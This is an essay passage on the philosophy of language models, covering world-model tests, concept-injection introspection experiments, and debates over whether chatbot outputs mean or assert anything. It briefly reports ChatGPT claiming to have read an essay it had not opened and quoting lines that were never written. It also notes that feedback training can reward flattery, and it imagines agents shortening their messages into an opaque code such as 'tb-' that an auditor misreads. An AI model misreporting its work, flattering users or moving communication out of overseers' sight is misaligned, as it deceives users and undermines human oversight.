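Othello may be an unusually favourable case. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections on their map. The models predicted a possible turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their internal activity also seemed to encode the taxi's location. By the tests that researchers had applied to Othello-GPT before editing its internal activity, these models had learned the map.

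Vafa and colleagues argue that tests of whether a model makes legal moves are too easy. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for a thousand, until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. (In Othello, by contrast, the untrained model nearly always broke the rules.) They propose two stricter tests. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different corners, it should recognise continuations that are possible from only one of them.

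The taxi models did badly on these tests. The street map the researchers reconstructed from each model's predictions contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also failed when a detour forced them off the expected route. Vafa and colleagues report that models of Othello and of logic puzzles can do very well on some tasks even when what they have learned is far from the true rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make a model's internal world model look sounder than it is, and cites a finding that Othello-GPT's world model is fragmented.

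Vafa and several co-authors then turned to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the paths of planets, and it predicted new paths very accurately. To find out what it had learned, they gave it a little data on a new task, predicting the forces acting on the planets, and examined its predictions for the rest. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have done this easily, but the forces this model predicted fitted a law that made no sense. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravitational forces did not emerge even after training on up to 20 billion tokens.

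The missing law shows that the model had a poor grasp of why planets move, but it leaves open whether any of the model's states stood for a planet's position. Ptolemy predicted the positions of planets fairly well from a wrong theory with no gravitational forces in it, and his thoughts were still about planets. The taxi results are more damaging. A tourist's bad sketch of Manhattan is still a map of Manhattan, but it has one mark for each corner, whichever route she took to get there. If a model treats the same corner as two different places when a taxi reaches it by two different routes, it is hard to say that the model has a state for that corner at all. It would be closer to Block's machine, in which nothing connects one stored conversation about tomatoes with another.

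### One state for three languages

Models trained on ordinary text are much harder to study, because nobody can write down the "position" that a paragraph about grief should produce. Researchers can still test whether different words lead to the same internal state. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the model's internal activity was common to all three. One shared pattern corresponded to smallness and another to finding an opposite, while separate patterns selected the language of the answer. When the team replaced the pattern for "small" with the one for "hot", the model answered with a word for "cold" in each language. When they replaced the pattern for opposites with one for synonyms, it gave a word for "little".

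So the model's handling of "small" involves more than a record of which English words appear near which others. The shared state can combine with different operations, as one would expect of a concept. But the state may connect the words only with one another, just as Merrill and colleagues' ideal learner could sort "2+6" and "8" into the same group without connecting either to eight of anything.

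In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a more general arrangement inside language models. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which most brain activity is automatic, but a small part is available to many processes at once, so we can report it and reason with it. To look for something similar in language models, they developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input of a calculation would change each output.) According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how an internal pattern affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

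They report that a model can describe these states when asked, maintain them when told to, and use them in reasoning steps that it never prints. For example, when a model is asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has, answering "eight" seems to require the idea of a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A state like that does far more than the photocell's, which can only start one tape.

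Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the result with global workspace theory as neuroscientists apply it to brains. Hugging Face's *J-Space* says that the work doesn't demonstrate whether the model has experiences. The lens is also limited as evidence of aboutness, because it labels each state with the word that the state makes more likely. It therefore finds links between inner states and words, whereas a sceptic about meaning was asking for links to things in the world, such as spiders.

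### Asking a model what it is thinking about

A chatbot that prints "I was thinking about bread" may be doing what the tape recorder does. Its training text is full of people reporting their thoughts, so it could produce that sentence whatever was going on inside it. We can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by changing those states and seeing whether the reports change.

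In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether several Claude models could detect a concept inserted into their internal activity. He recorded a model's activity when someone asked it to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly stands for bread. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could insert "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the numbers for bread to the model's activity while it read the question and answered. On others he added nothing.

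The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials where he added nothing, Opus 4.1 never reported a thought. He counted an answer only if the model reported a thought before it mentioned the word. Without this rule, a model that the added numbers had pushed into printing "bread" for no reason could have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. The numbers also didn't make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions.

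In one failed trial, after Lindsey inserted "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Some successful replies included details he could not check, such as that a thought felt like a whisper, and he warns that models may have made these up.

In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated prompt, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually called the word an accident. If he added the numbers for bread to the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation. A tape recorder has no comparable way to distinguish its own words from someone else's, because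 it doesn't choose words.

### The apple problem

Several groups have since repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. Neither model reported an inserted thought when there was none, in 30 trials for one and 50 for the other. At its best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an inserted thought on 53.9 per cent of trials, but it never named the right one on more than 13.9 per cent. When it named a wrong one, its answer was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time.

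Someone who could see the contents of the box, but not clearly, might say "cake" for bread, while someone who could only tell that the box wasn't empty might say "apple" every time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect *that* something unusual has happened but not *what*, and that they name the right concept only because the inserted numbers push them towards saying it. The models' "yes" answers also call for some caution. At one setting, Qwen said on 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed on 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it reported thoughts of its own more often than it made either claim.

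Other results partly support Lederman and Mahowald's account. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 3 27B, noticing an insertion and naming it depend on largely separate processes in different layers. The model tends to answer "no" by default, and an unusual disturbance in an earlier layer suppresses that tendency. But *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that in a version of the experiment with images, Gemma both detected and named the concept on 34.7 per cent of trials, with three false alarms in 972. Gemma also named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than when the researchers inserted the numbers without asking, which is hard to explain if the numbers merely make the model produce a word. A smaller Qwen model fitted the account much better, since it noticed 61 per cent of insertions but named only 3.3 per cent.

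*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested Gemma before it had any training as a chatbot. Gemma claimed to detect a thought on about 40 per cent of trials with an inserted thought and 42.3 per cent of trials without one, as the tape-recorder objection predicts. The false alarms disappeared only with later training, and they can come back. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a version of Llama answered correctly on 75.2 per cent of trials under one set of instructions, but false alarms rose to 97 per cent when the prompt included a document in favour of machine introspection.

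The most serious criticism is that a model that succeeds in Lindsey's experiment may have detected only that something was odd, because the trials with altered internal activity were also exactly the trials where something was odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two by adding trials in which they left the internal activity alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often called these trials inserted thoughts as well. They still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart when given "someone manipulated the text" as a separate answer. Lindsey's own Claude models weren't available for this test.

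Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score wouldn't prove introspection. A program could measure the overall size of a model's internal numbers and print "my activations were altered" whenever that size passed a limit. This program would be like the photocell that triggers a tape, except that it would respond to an unusual internal state instead of a red light. They think full introspection requires a second state that is *about* the first, and that varying with the first state isn't enough to make the second one about it.

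Singh and colleagues are right that the experiments don't establish this, but their extra test may be too strict. A woman with a tune in her head may not know whether she heard it on the radio or it came to her, but she is still right that she has it in her head. Singh and colleagues accept in a footnote that a genuine monitor might not know where its states came from. There is also evidence of other kinds. For instance, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a set of tests to argue that leading models have access to their own dispositions that an outside observer lacks.

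The tape-recorder objection therefore fails as a general claim about models' reports about themselves, because some of those reports do depend on the states they describe. It is still a good reason to distrust any particular report. If a model detects a strong disturbance one time in five, even after researchers have told it what to look for, we have little reason to believe its unprompted remark that it is enjoying the conversation.

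### Discs, villages or squiggles

Searle could accept every one of these results. Suppose the man in the room is working through Othello-GPT's arithmetic by hand, and a researcher changes some of the figures on his paper. He carries on and passes a different symbol under the door. He never learns that the figures corresponded to a board, or that Othello exists. Searle would say that the researchers supplied the board, as the programmers supplied the story about the hamburger, and that the model contains only more squiggles. A rule for passing out the Chinese for "I detect an injected thought" whenever certain totals looked unusual wouldn't help the man understand the symbols either.

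Part of this is hard to accept, because although the researchers supplied the labels, changing one pattern changes exactly the moves that depend on one square, and that would be true even if nobody had ever looked for the pattern. But the pattern's role doesn't determine which world it belongs to. A war game in which two armies capture villages by surrounding them, with rules that match Othello's at every step, would produce the same lists of moves, and a model trained on them could have the same numbers as Othello-GPT. Nothing inside the model would make its states about discs rather than villages.

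A causal theorist or a teleosemanticist would expect this, because both look outside the model to settle the question. The 20 million Othello games came from a program that chose legal moves at random, so there were no discs for any state to be about, only a computer's record of an imaginary board. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 110,000 games from human championships, whose history leads back to people moving discs. Its inner board was less accurate, with a probe error of 9.4 per cent at best. On a theory that relies on history, this less accurate model may be the only one of the two with states about discs.

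If a chatbot's state for "horse" responded only to a few neighbouring words, as the wolf classifier responded to snow, these theorists would have to give up the claim that the state was about horses. Their claim would be much stronger if the state responded to pictures of horses, descriptions of them and questions that never use the word, and if changing the state changed what the model said in all these cases. Experiments can decide between those possibilities, and can test whether a model's report about itself depends on the state it describes. But they can't settle whether a state that passes all the tests has original intentionality, because Searle allowed from the start that the man might follow a program with any internal organisation.

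## A chatbot's sentence about a bat in the window

A woman hears scrabbling in her attic, goes up and photographs the skylight. She sends the picture to a chatbot and asks what is making the noise. The chatbot prints "A bat is stuck in the window", so she shuts the attic door and phones a wildlife charity.

Suppose the chatbot has an internal state that responds to pictures of bats, descriptions of them and questions about flying mammals. We can still ask whether its sentence means anything, whether the chatbot means anything by it, and whether the chatbot asserts it. To assert something is to present it as true, so that other people can hold you to it if it is false. With human speakers, the answers to these questions can differ. A cook who says the kettle is boiling may mean that her guest should make the tea, but she asserts only that the kettle is boiling. An actor who speaks her line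 on stage asserts nothing, though the words keep their meaning.

### Which bat?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a sentence like the chatbot's has no meaning. They imagine a speaker named Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket or baseball bat, so they naturally assume she means the sports equipment, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If that is right, her intention determines which kind of bat her word stands for, even when her hearers have good reason to interpret it differently.

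They then argue that the point holds for all words. In Britain, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car, but in Canada it is about footwear, so the speaker's intention also settles which variety of English she is speaking. More generally, nothing in a string of letters makes it English. The same string could belong to endlessly many possible languages and mean something different in each. So even a word with only one meaning in English needs a speaker who is using it as English. Their argument runs as follows:

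1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about what they mean.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

The intentions they have in mind require little of a speaker. Sita doesn't have to think about the rules of English or be able to state them. She has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and it is enough that a thought containing the animal concept led her to speak.

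Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots, and explain this by saying that readers give the output an "ersatz" meaning. The woman in the attic treats the sentence as if a competent English speaker had produced it, and chooses the reading most relevant to her question and most likely to teach her something. On their view, she can't be right or wrong about which kind of bat the chatbot meant. She might interpret the same sentence in the same way if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell it.

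But an ant's trail would tell her nothing about her attic, whereas the chatbot's sentence depends on her photograph and would have been different if it had shown a wasps' nest. This doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because a calculator's display also depends on which keys someone presses. It does mean that the reader's pretence can't fully explain why she learns something true.

### Slips of the tongue

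Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the first premise based on evidence from human speech. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She has given a false answer and loses the point, even if everyone can tell that it was a slip. She never intended to use the word "rats", so her intention can't be what gave it its meaning. Similarly, a doctor might send a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm" when he meant it for his child. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

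Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the contestant did intend to speak English, and that this general intention gave "rats" its English meaning. But then they would need a different explanation for Sita, whose general intention to speak English doesn't determine which kind of bat she is talking about. Stone and Stojnić can explain both cases the same way. On their view, the word a person utters depends on which entry in her mental vocabulary her brain selected, whether or not she meant to select it. The contestant's brain selected "rat" by mistake, and Sita's selected the word for the animal.

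The word "bat" for the animal goes back to a medieval name for it, while the word "bat" for the club goes back to Old English. Stone and Stojnić hold that a speaker uses one word rather than the other if the entry she selects from her vocabulary traces back through that word's history. They think language models select words in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this, arguing that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about the animal or the club.

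That is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that each layer of the network then replaces the list with a mixture that also draws on the surrounding words, giving some more weight than others. After a few layers, "bat" in a sentence about wings has a different list from "bat" in a sentence about innings. Stone and Stojnić cite studies in which models separated the senses of ambiguous words this way. So there can be a fact about which word the chatbot selected in reply to the woman's photograph, and she could be wrong about it.

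The same mistake weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's replies to the idea that a model's words borrow their reference from other people's use. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a name in an AI system refers to the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one encoding for "Muhammad", so if most of its information came from texts about a famous boxer, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score. But a model can associate the name with boxing in one conversation and with a bank account in another, so it needn't mix up the two men.

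Grindrod takes from Millikan a different account of how words can keep their meaning without a speaker's intentions. Millikan holds that words have functions, as hearts and beavers' tail-slaps do. People keep saying "bat" partly because it gets hearers to think about bats, which is often useful to both sides. A particular use of the word has this function if the word's past success in doing so helps explain why somebody or something produced it. The chatbot's sentence meets this condition because the model learned from many texts written by people who used "bat" to get readers to think about bats. The ant's trail doesn't meet it, so the trail means nothing. A word can have its function even when nobody intends anything by it, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

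This also answers the point about possible languages. The chatbot's string of letters is English, and not some other language that happens to look the same, because it descends from what English speakers wrote. Its history, like a speaker's intention, can settle which word has been used, so the first premise seems too strong. The premise also fits ordinary practice badly, since we take a printed sentence to mean something without first asking who or what printed it.

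### What a chatbot would have to have

The second premise matters even if the first is false, because a chatbot can mean something *by* its words only if it has something like intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for doubting that it does. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so if it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict tokens, which often aren't whole words. The same kind of network can be trained on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers indicates that they stand for language. The model also chooses each token partly at random.

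Some of these reasons would also count against people. Speech reaches a child as a continuous stream of sound, and she has to work out where the words begin and end. In Stone and Stojnić's example, "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". Nerve signals from the ear carry no label marking them as about sounds. The point about randomness is better because we can test it. Suppose the woman sends her photograph twenty times. If the chatbot answers "A bat is trapped in your skylight" once and "There's a bat caught in the window" another time, chance has affected only the wording. If some of the answers are about a glove or a cricket bat, it is much less plausible that a single thought lies behind them.

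Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply to the suggestion that a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role. This suggestion works best for a word like "and", which doesn't stand for any object. Perhaps a model means "and" if it moves from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and back again. They answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, and that "and" joins claims only if there are claims to join. This is right, and it shows how much their second premise depends on the content of a model's internal states. On their account, Sita intends the animal because a thought about animals caused her words. If the chatbot printed "bat" because of an internal state about bats, it has much of what they require, but if that state isn't about anything, the chatbot has no real intentions. So the premise can't settle whether a model's states have content, because it already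 assumes an answer.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a positive answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). As Grindrod explains their view, a state can be about something in the world if it has the right causal links to it and the system has a function that concerns the world. They think the causal links can run through text, as our links to Aristotle do. The function is harder to find, because a model trained only to predict text succeeds or fails by whether it predicts the next token, whatever the world is like. Training on feedback adds another standard. If people reward the model for true answers, the states that help it give true answers about bats survive partly because of facts about bats. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some models' internal states can refer to the world in this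 way, but they take no position on whether such models understand language or perform linguistic acts.

However, the people who give feedback reward what they *believe* to be true, or what pleases them. Stone and Stojnić describe research showing that raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports a user's mistake. Training may then give the model's states the function of producing answers that people will approve of. This is the wolf classifier's problem again, with approval in place of the label on the photograph. But when software runs code that a model has written, the feedback depends on what the code does, not on anyone's opinion. The test may be badly designed, but flattery won't help the model pass it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument therefore gives us more reason to think that a model's states are about the programs it writes than that they are about bats in attics.

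Grindrod objects that training on feedback is too minor a stage to make the difference between having content and having none. Most of a model's abilities come from predicting text, and GPT-3 was already impressive without this further training. But a small step can matter a great deal to what something is for. A locksmith may take only a minute to cut a factory-made blank, but the cutting makes it the key to a particular door. The later training is also more than a filter on the model's output, since it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, as Lin points out. Grindrod would have a stronger objection if he asked which of the model's states the later training had shaped.

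Cappelen and Dever argue more directly in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which Stone and Stojnić discuss at length. They hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that knows, believes and wants things and makes assertions. They start from what users observe. We make sense of a chatbot by ascribing a whole network of attitudes and abilities to it, and they think these ascriptions work so well that philosophers should be slow to overrule them. If our theories of communication imply that such a system can't mean anything, they suspect we built the theories too closely around human beings.

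Cappelen and Dever also point out that people who chat with ELIZA soon lose the impression that they are dealing with someone, but people who use current chatbots don't. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make two objections. The first is that chatbots can become less accurate in long conversations, but so can tired people. The second is that a chatbot that stayed consistent might only be better than ELIZA at producing the same illusion. This objection is much stronger, because Block's machine would always stay consistent. Stone and Stojnić add that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist of. Cappelen and Dever are right that we shouldn't dismiss good evidence just because it comes from a machine. But we would learn more about whether the chatbot meant the animal by changing its internal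 state for bats and seeing what it said next than by observing its manner in conversation.

### A library or a librarian?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a cultural technology, like a printing press or a library. A library passes on what authors have written but has no opinions of its own, whereas a librarian can tell you something that isn't in any of the books. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) asks which of the two a model resembles.

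Lederman and Mahowald use a series of simpler machines to answer the objection that the library view can't explain how a model produces new sentences that mean something. If a page of a biography falls into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make a copy. A program that copies single words at random from a pile of books also produces words that refer. If by luck it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word has a meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald hold that the sentence as a whole doesn't, because only chance put the words together. Now take a program that copies a real sentence and replaces any name in it with another. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, so it means something, even though no author wrote it. The name comes from one text and the structure from another, and the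 program reliably keeps the structure intact. They argue that a language model can produce new sentences with borrowed meaning in much the same way, though it preserves far subtler features of the texts it learned from.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy has a meaning only because it preserves the meaning of the original, and that language models aren't sensitive to meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would have the same parameters and print the same sentences. That's true, but a photocopier would also copy that community's books as faithfully as ours. A copy means what it does because of where the original came from, and the copier needn't be sensitive to that. The example also depends on an unlikely match between the two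 sets of texts. If "bat" meant "umbrella" in their language, they would use the word mostly when it rained, unless their world differed from ours in a way that exactly made up for the difference in meaning.

The library view is less good at explaining new names. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools, to check its accounts. The agent finds forty invoices with the same rounding error, calls them "the Thursday batch" in its notes, and uses that name for the rest of the job. As when a chatbot gave a stray cat the name Marmalade, there is no earlier use from which the name could borrow its reference.

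A defender of the library view could say that the name is short for a description, such as "the invoices whose totals are a penny short", and that English speakers supply the meaning of every word in it. But suppose the agent's notes are wrong and the totals are really a penny too *high*. The agent still opens the right forty files, corrects them and counts them as the Thursday batch. It seems clear that the name stands for the invoices the agent has been dealing with, not for whatever fits the mistaken description.

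The defender might then say that the agent's notes list invoice numbers, which refer to the invoices because an accountant assigned them, and that the name could get its reference from those numbers. This is a better answer, but nobody apart from the agent made "the Thursday batch" stand for that list. Computers can assign new names without having intentions, as when a hospital's system gives a number to a new patient. But that number refers to her because people set up a rule that each new number stands for whoever is being registered, and nobody set up such a rule for "the Thursday batch".

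Lederman and Mahowald conclude that examples like this are evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A librarian can name a new shelf because she wants to talk about it, and the simplest explanation of the agent's behaviour is that it has a similar purpose. Their conclusion depends on interpretationism, but they think anyone who gives that view some chance of being true should count new names as some evidence.

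Stone and Stojnić deny that introducing a new name requires intentions. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe the person. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed after falling from power. Lederman and Mahowald took this to be Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind but gets the history wrong, so the description fits Robespierre. They say the friend's text is about Robespierre, whatever the friend intended.

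But most of that description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, something besides the description must determine that. We could ask GPT-4 where Marion Starlight was born. If it regularly answered Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, and gave other details from his life, that would suggest that a state connected with Robespierre had produced the description. In this respect the state would have the same role as Sita's intention.

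Grindrod's view of names also needs adjusting for agents. Following the philosopher Gareth Evans, he distinguishes the producers of a name, who deal with the thing it names and add to what people know about it, from consumers, who only pick up the name and the information that goes with it from others. He counts language models as consumers. That fits a model that writes about Aristotle, but an agent that opens and corrects the invoices it has named looks more like a producer.

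### Who answers for a false answer?

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which ChatGPT helped her choose essays to send to a literary agent. According to Stone and Stojnić, ChatGPT called one essay "stunning" without having opened it. When she grew suspicious, it told her that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can't describe what went wrong unless ChatGPT's sentences mean something, because a meaningless sentence can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the sentences were false only on Guinzburg's reading. This reply is consistent, but any English speaker would read the sentences the same way, so it leaves less difference between "ersatz" and ordinary meaning than the name suggests.

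Whether ChatGPT asserted these falsehoods is a separate matter. We often hold people answerable for sentences that nobody composed. If a bank's computer sends you a letter saying that your account is overdrawn, the bank has told you so, though nobody there wrote or read the letter. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for what a chatbot on its website had told a passenger about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. So a chatbot's sentence can count as an assertion by the company that deploys it. It doesn't follow that the chatbot itself asserts anything, and Fenoglio would say that it can't as long as only people bear the consequences of a false claim.

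The positions therefore disagree about different things:

| Position | Do the words mean anything? | Does the chatbot mean anything by them? | Does the chatbot assert anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, readers only treat them as if they did | No | No |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | Doubtful, since it probably lacks the intentions | Left open |
| Grindrod | Yes | Not claimed | Left open |
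| The library view | Yes, by borrowing | No | No |
| *The Vector Grounding Problem* | Some internal states refer | Left open | Left open |
| Cappelen and Dever (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fenoglio | Only through people's use of them | No | No |
| Searle | Yes, but only because of people | No | No |

Most of these philosophers can agree that the woman in the attic received a meaningful English sentence. They disagree much more about whether anyone or anything was telling her about a bat. Stone and Stojnić doubt that a chatbot has communicative intentions, partly because training rewards text that raters like, whatever claim the text expresses. But a courtier who cares only about pleasing the king still means something by his compliments, so long as he tries to please the king by getting him to believe something. For a chatbot, the relevant evidence would be whether its choice of words depends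 on what it represents its reader as believing.

### Messages that nobody reads

Searle wrote in 1980 that whatever intentionality computers seem to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them. That was easy to accept when a person typed every question and read every answer. In 2026 an AI agent can plan a task, use tools and exchange messages with other agents for hours. As Lin points out, the model still only predicts tokens, but the system as a whole acts and responds to the effects of its actions.

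Suppose the agent that checked the invoices sends another agent the message "Leave out the Thursday batch". The second agent leaves out the forty invoices and calculates a new total. No person reads the message until an auditor opens the log a week later.

The meaning of this message is hard to trace to its programmers' intentions. When a railway's display shows that a train is late, engineers have decided in advance how to turn the data into words, so we can trace the words' meaning to what the engineers intended. Stone and Stojnić point out that a chatbot's developers don't choose what its particular phrases will refer to. No user has interpreted the message yet, either. Searle's best answer is that the message is in English. A letter lost in the post still means something, because its words belong to a language that people speak. But this answer widens his claim a good deal, from the people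 who program and use the computer to everyone who speaks English, most of whom have never heard of it.

Now suppose that after many such messages the agents have shortened this one to "tb-", which no person has ever used. The auditor finds it in the log and takes it for an order to delete the invoices. She could discover her mistake by looking at what the second agent did each time it received the message. If she can be wrong about what "tb-" meant, her interpretation can't be what gave it its meaning.

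Searle could compare her to a botanist who misreads a tree's rings. The rings are a natural sign, and we can be wrong about what they indicate even though nobody means anything by them. But "tb-" can itself be wrong. If the first agent sends it when the invoices are in order, the second will leave out figures it should have included. Millikan could explain this as she explains the beaver's splash. If the agents kept using "tb-" because leaving out the invoices led to correct totals, then "tb-" means that the invoices should be left out, and sending it when they shouldn't be is a mistake. That history may cover only a few hours of one job, and it is debatable whether that is enough to give a signal a function.

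Searle could also answer that the meaning of "tb-" might derive from the company's purposes, since the company wants correct accounts and "tb-" helps to produce them. A cog in a mechanical calculator can likewise stand for a carried 1, even if the calculator's owner has never thought about carrying. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the message gets its content from the job it does in a larger task, since nobody has had the thought it expresses. Searle would then be relying on much the same notion of function as Millikan, except that he thinks a function always depends on what people value.

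None of this shows that either agent understands the message. We could replace each of them with a man in a room who follows a rule book. The first man hands out a slip marked "tb-", the second looks it up and crosses forty numbers off a list, and neither knows that the numbers belong to invoices. The signal could have a meaning that no reader gave it, and Searle could still deny that either man knew that meaning.
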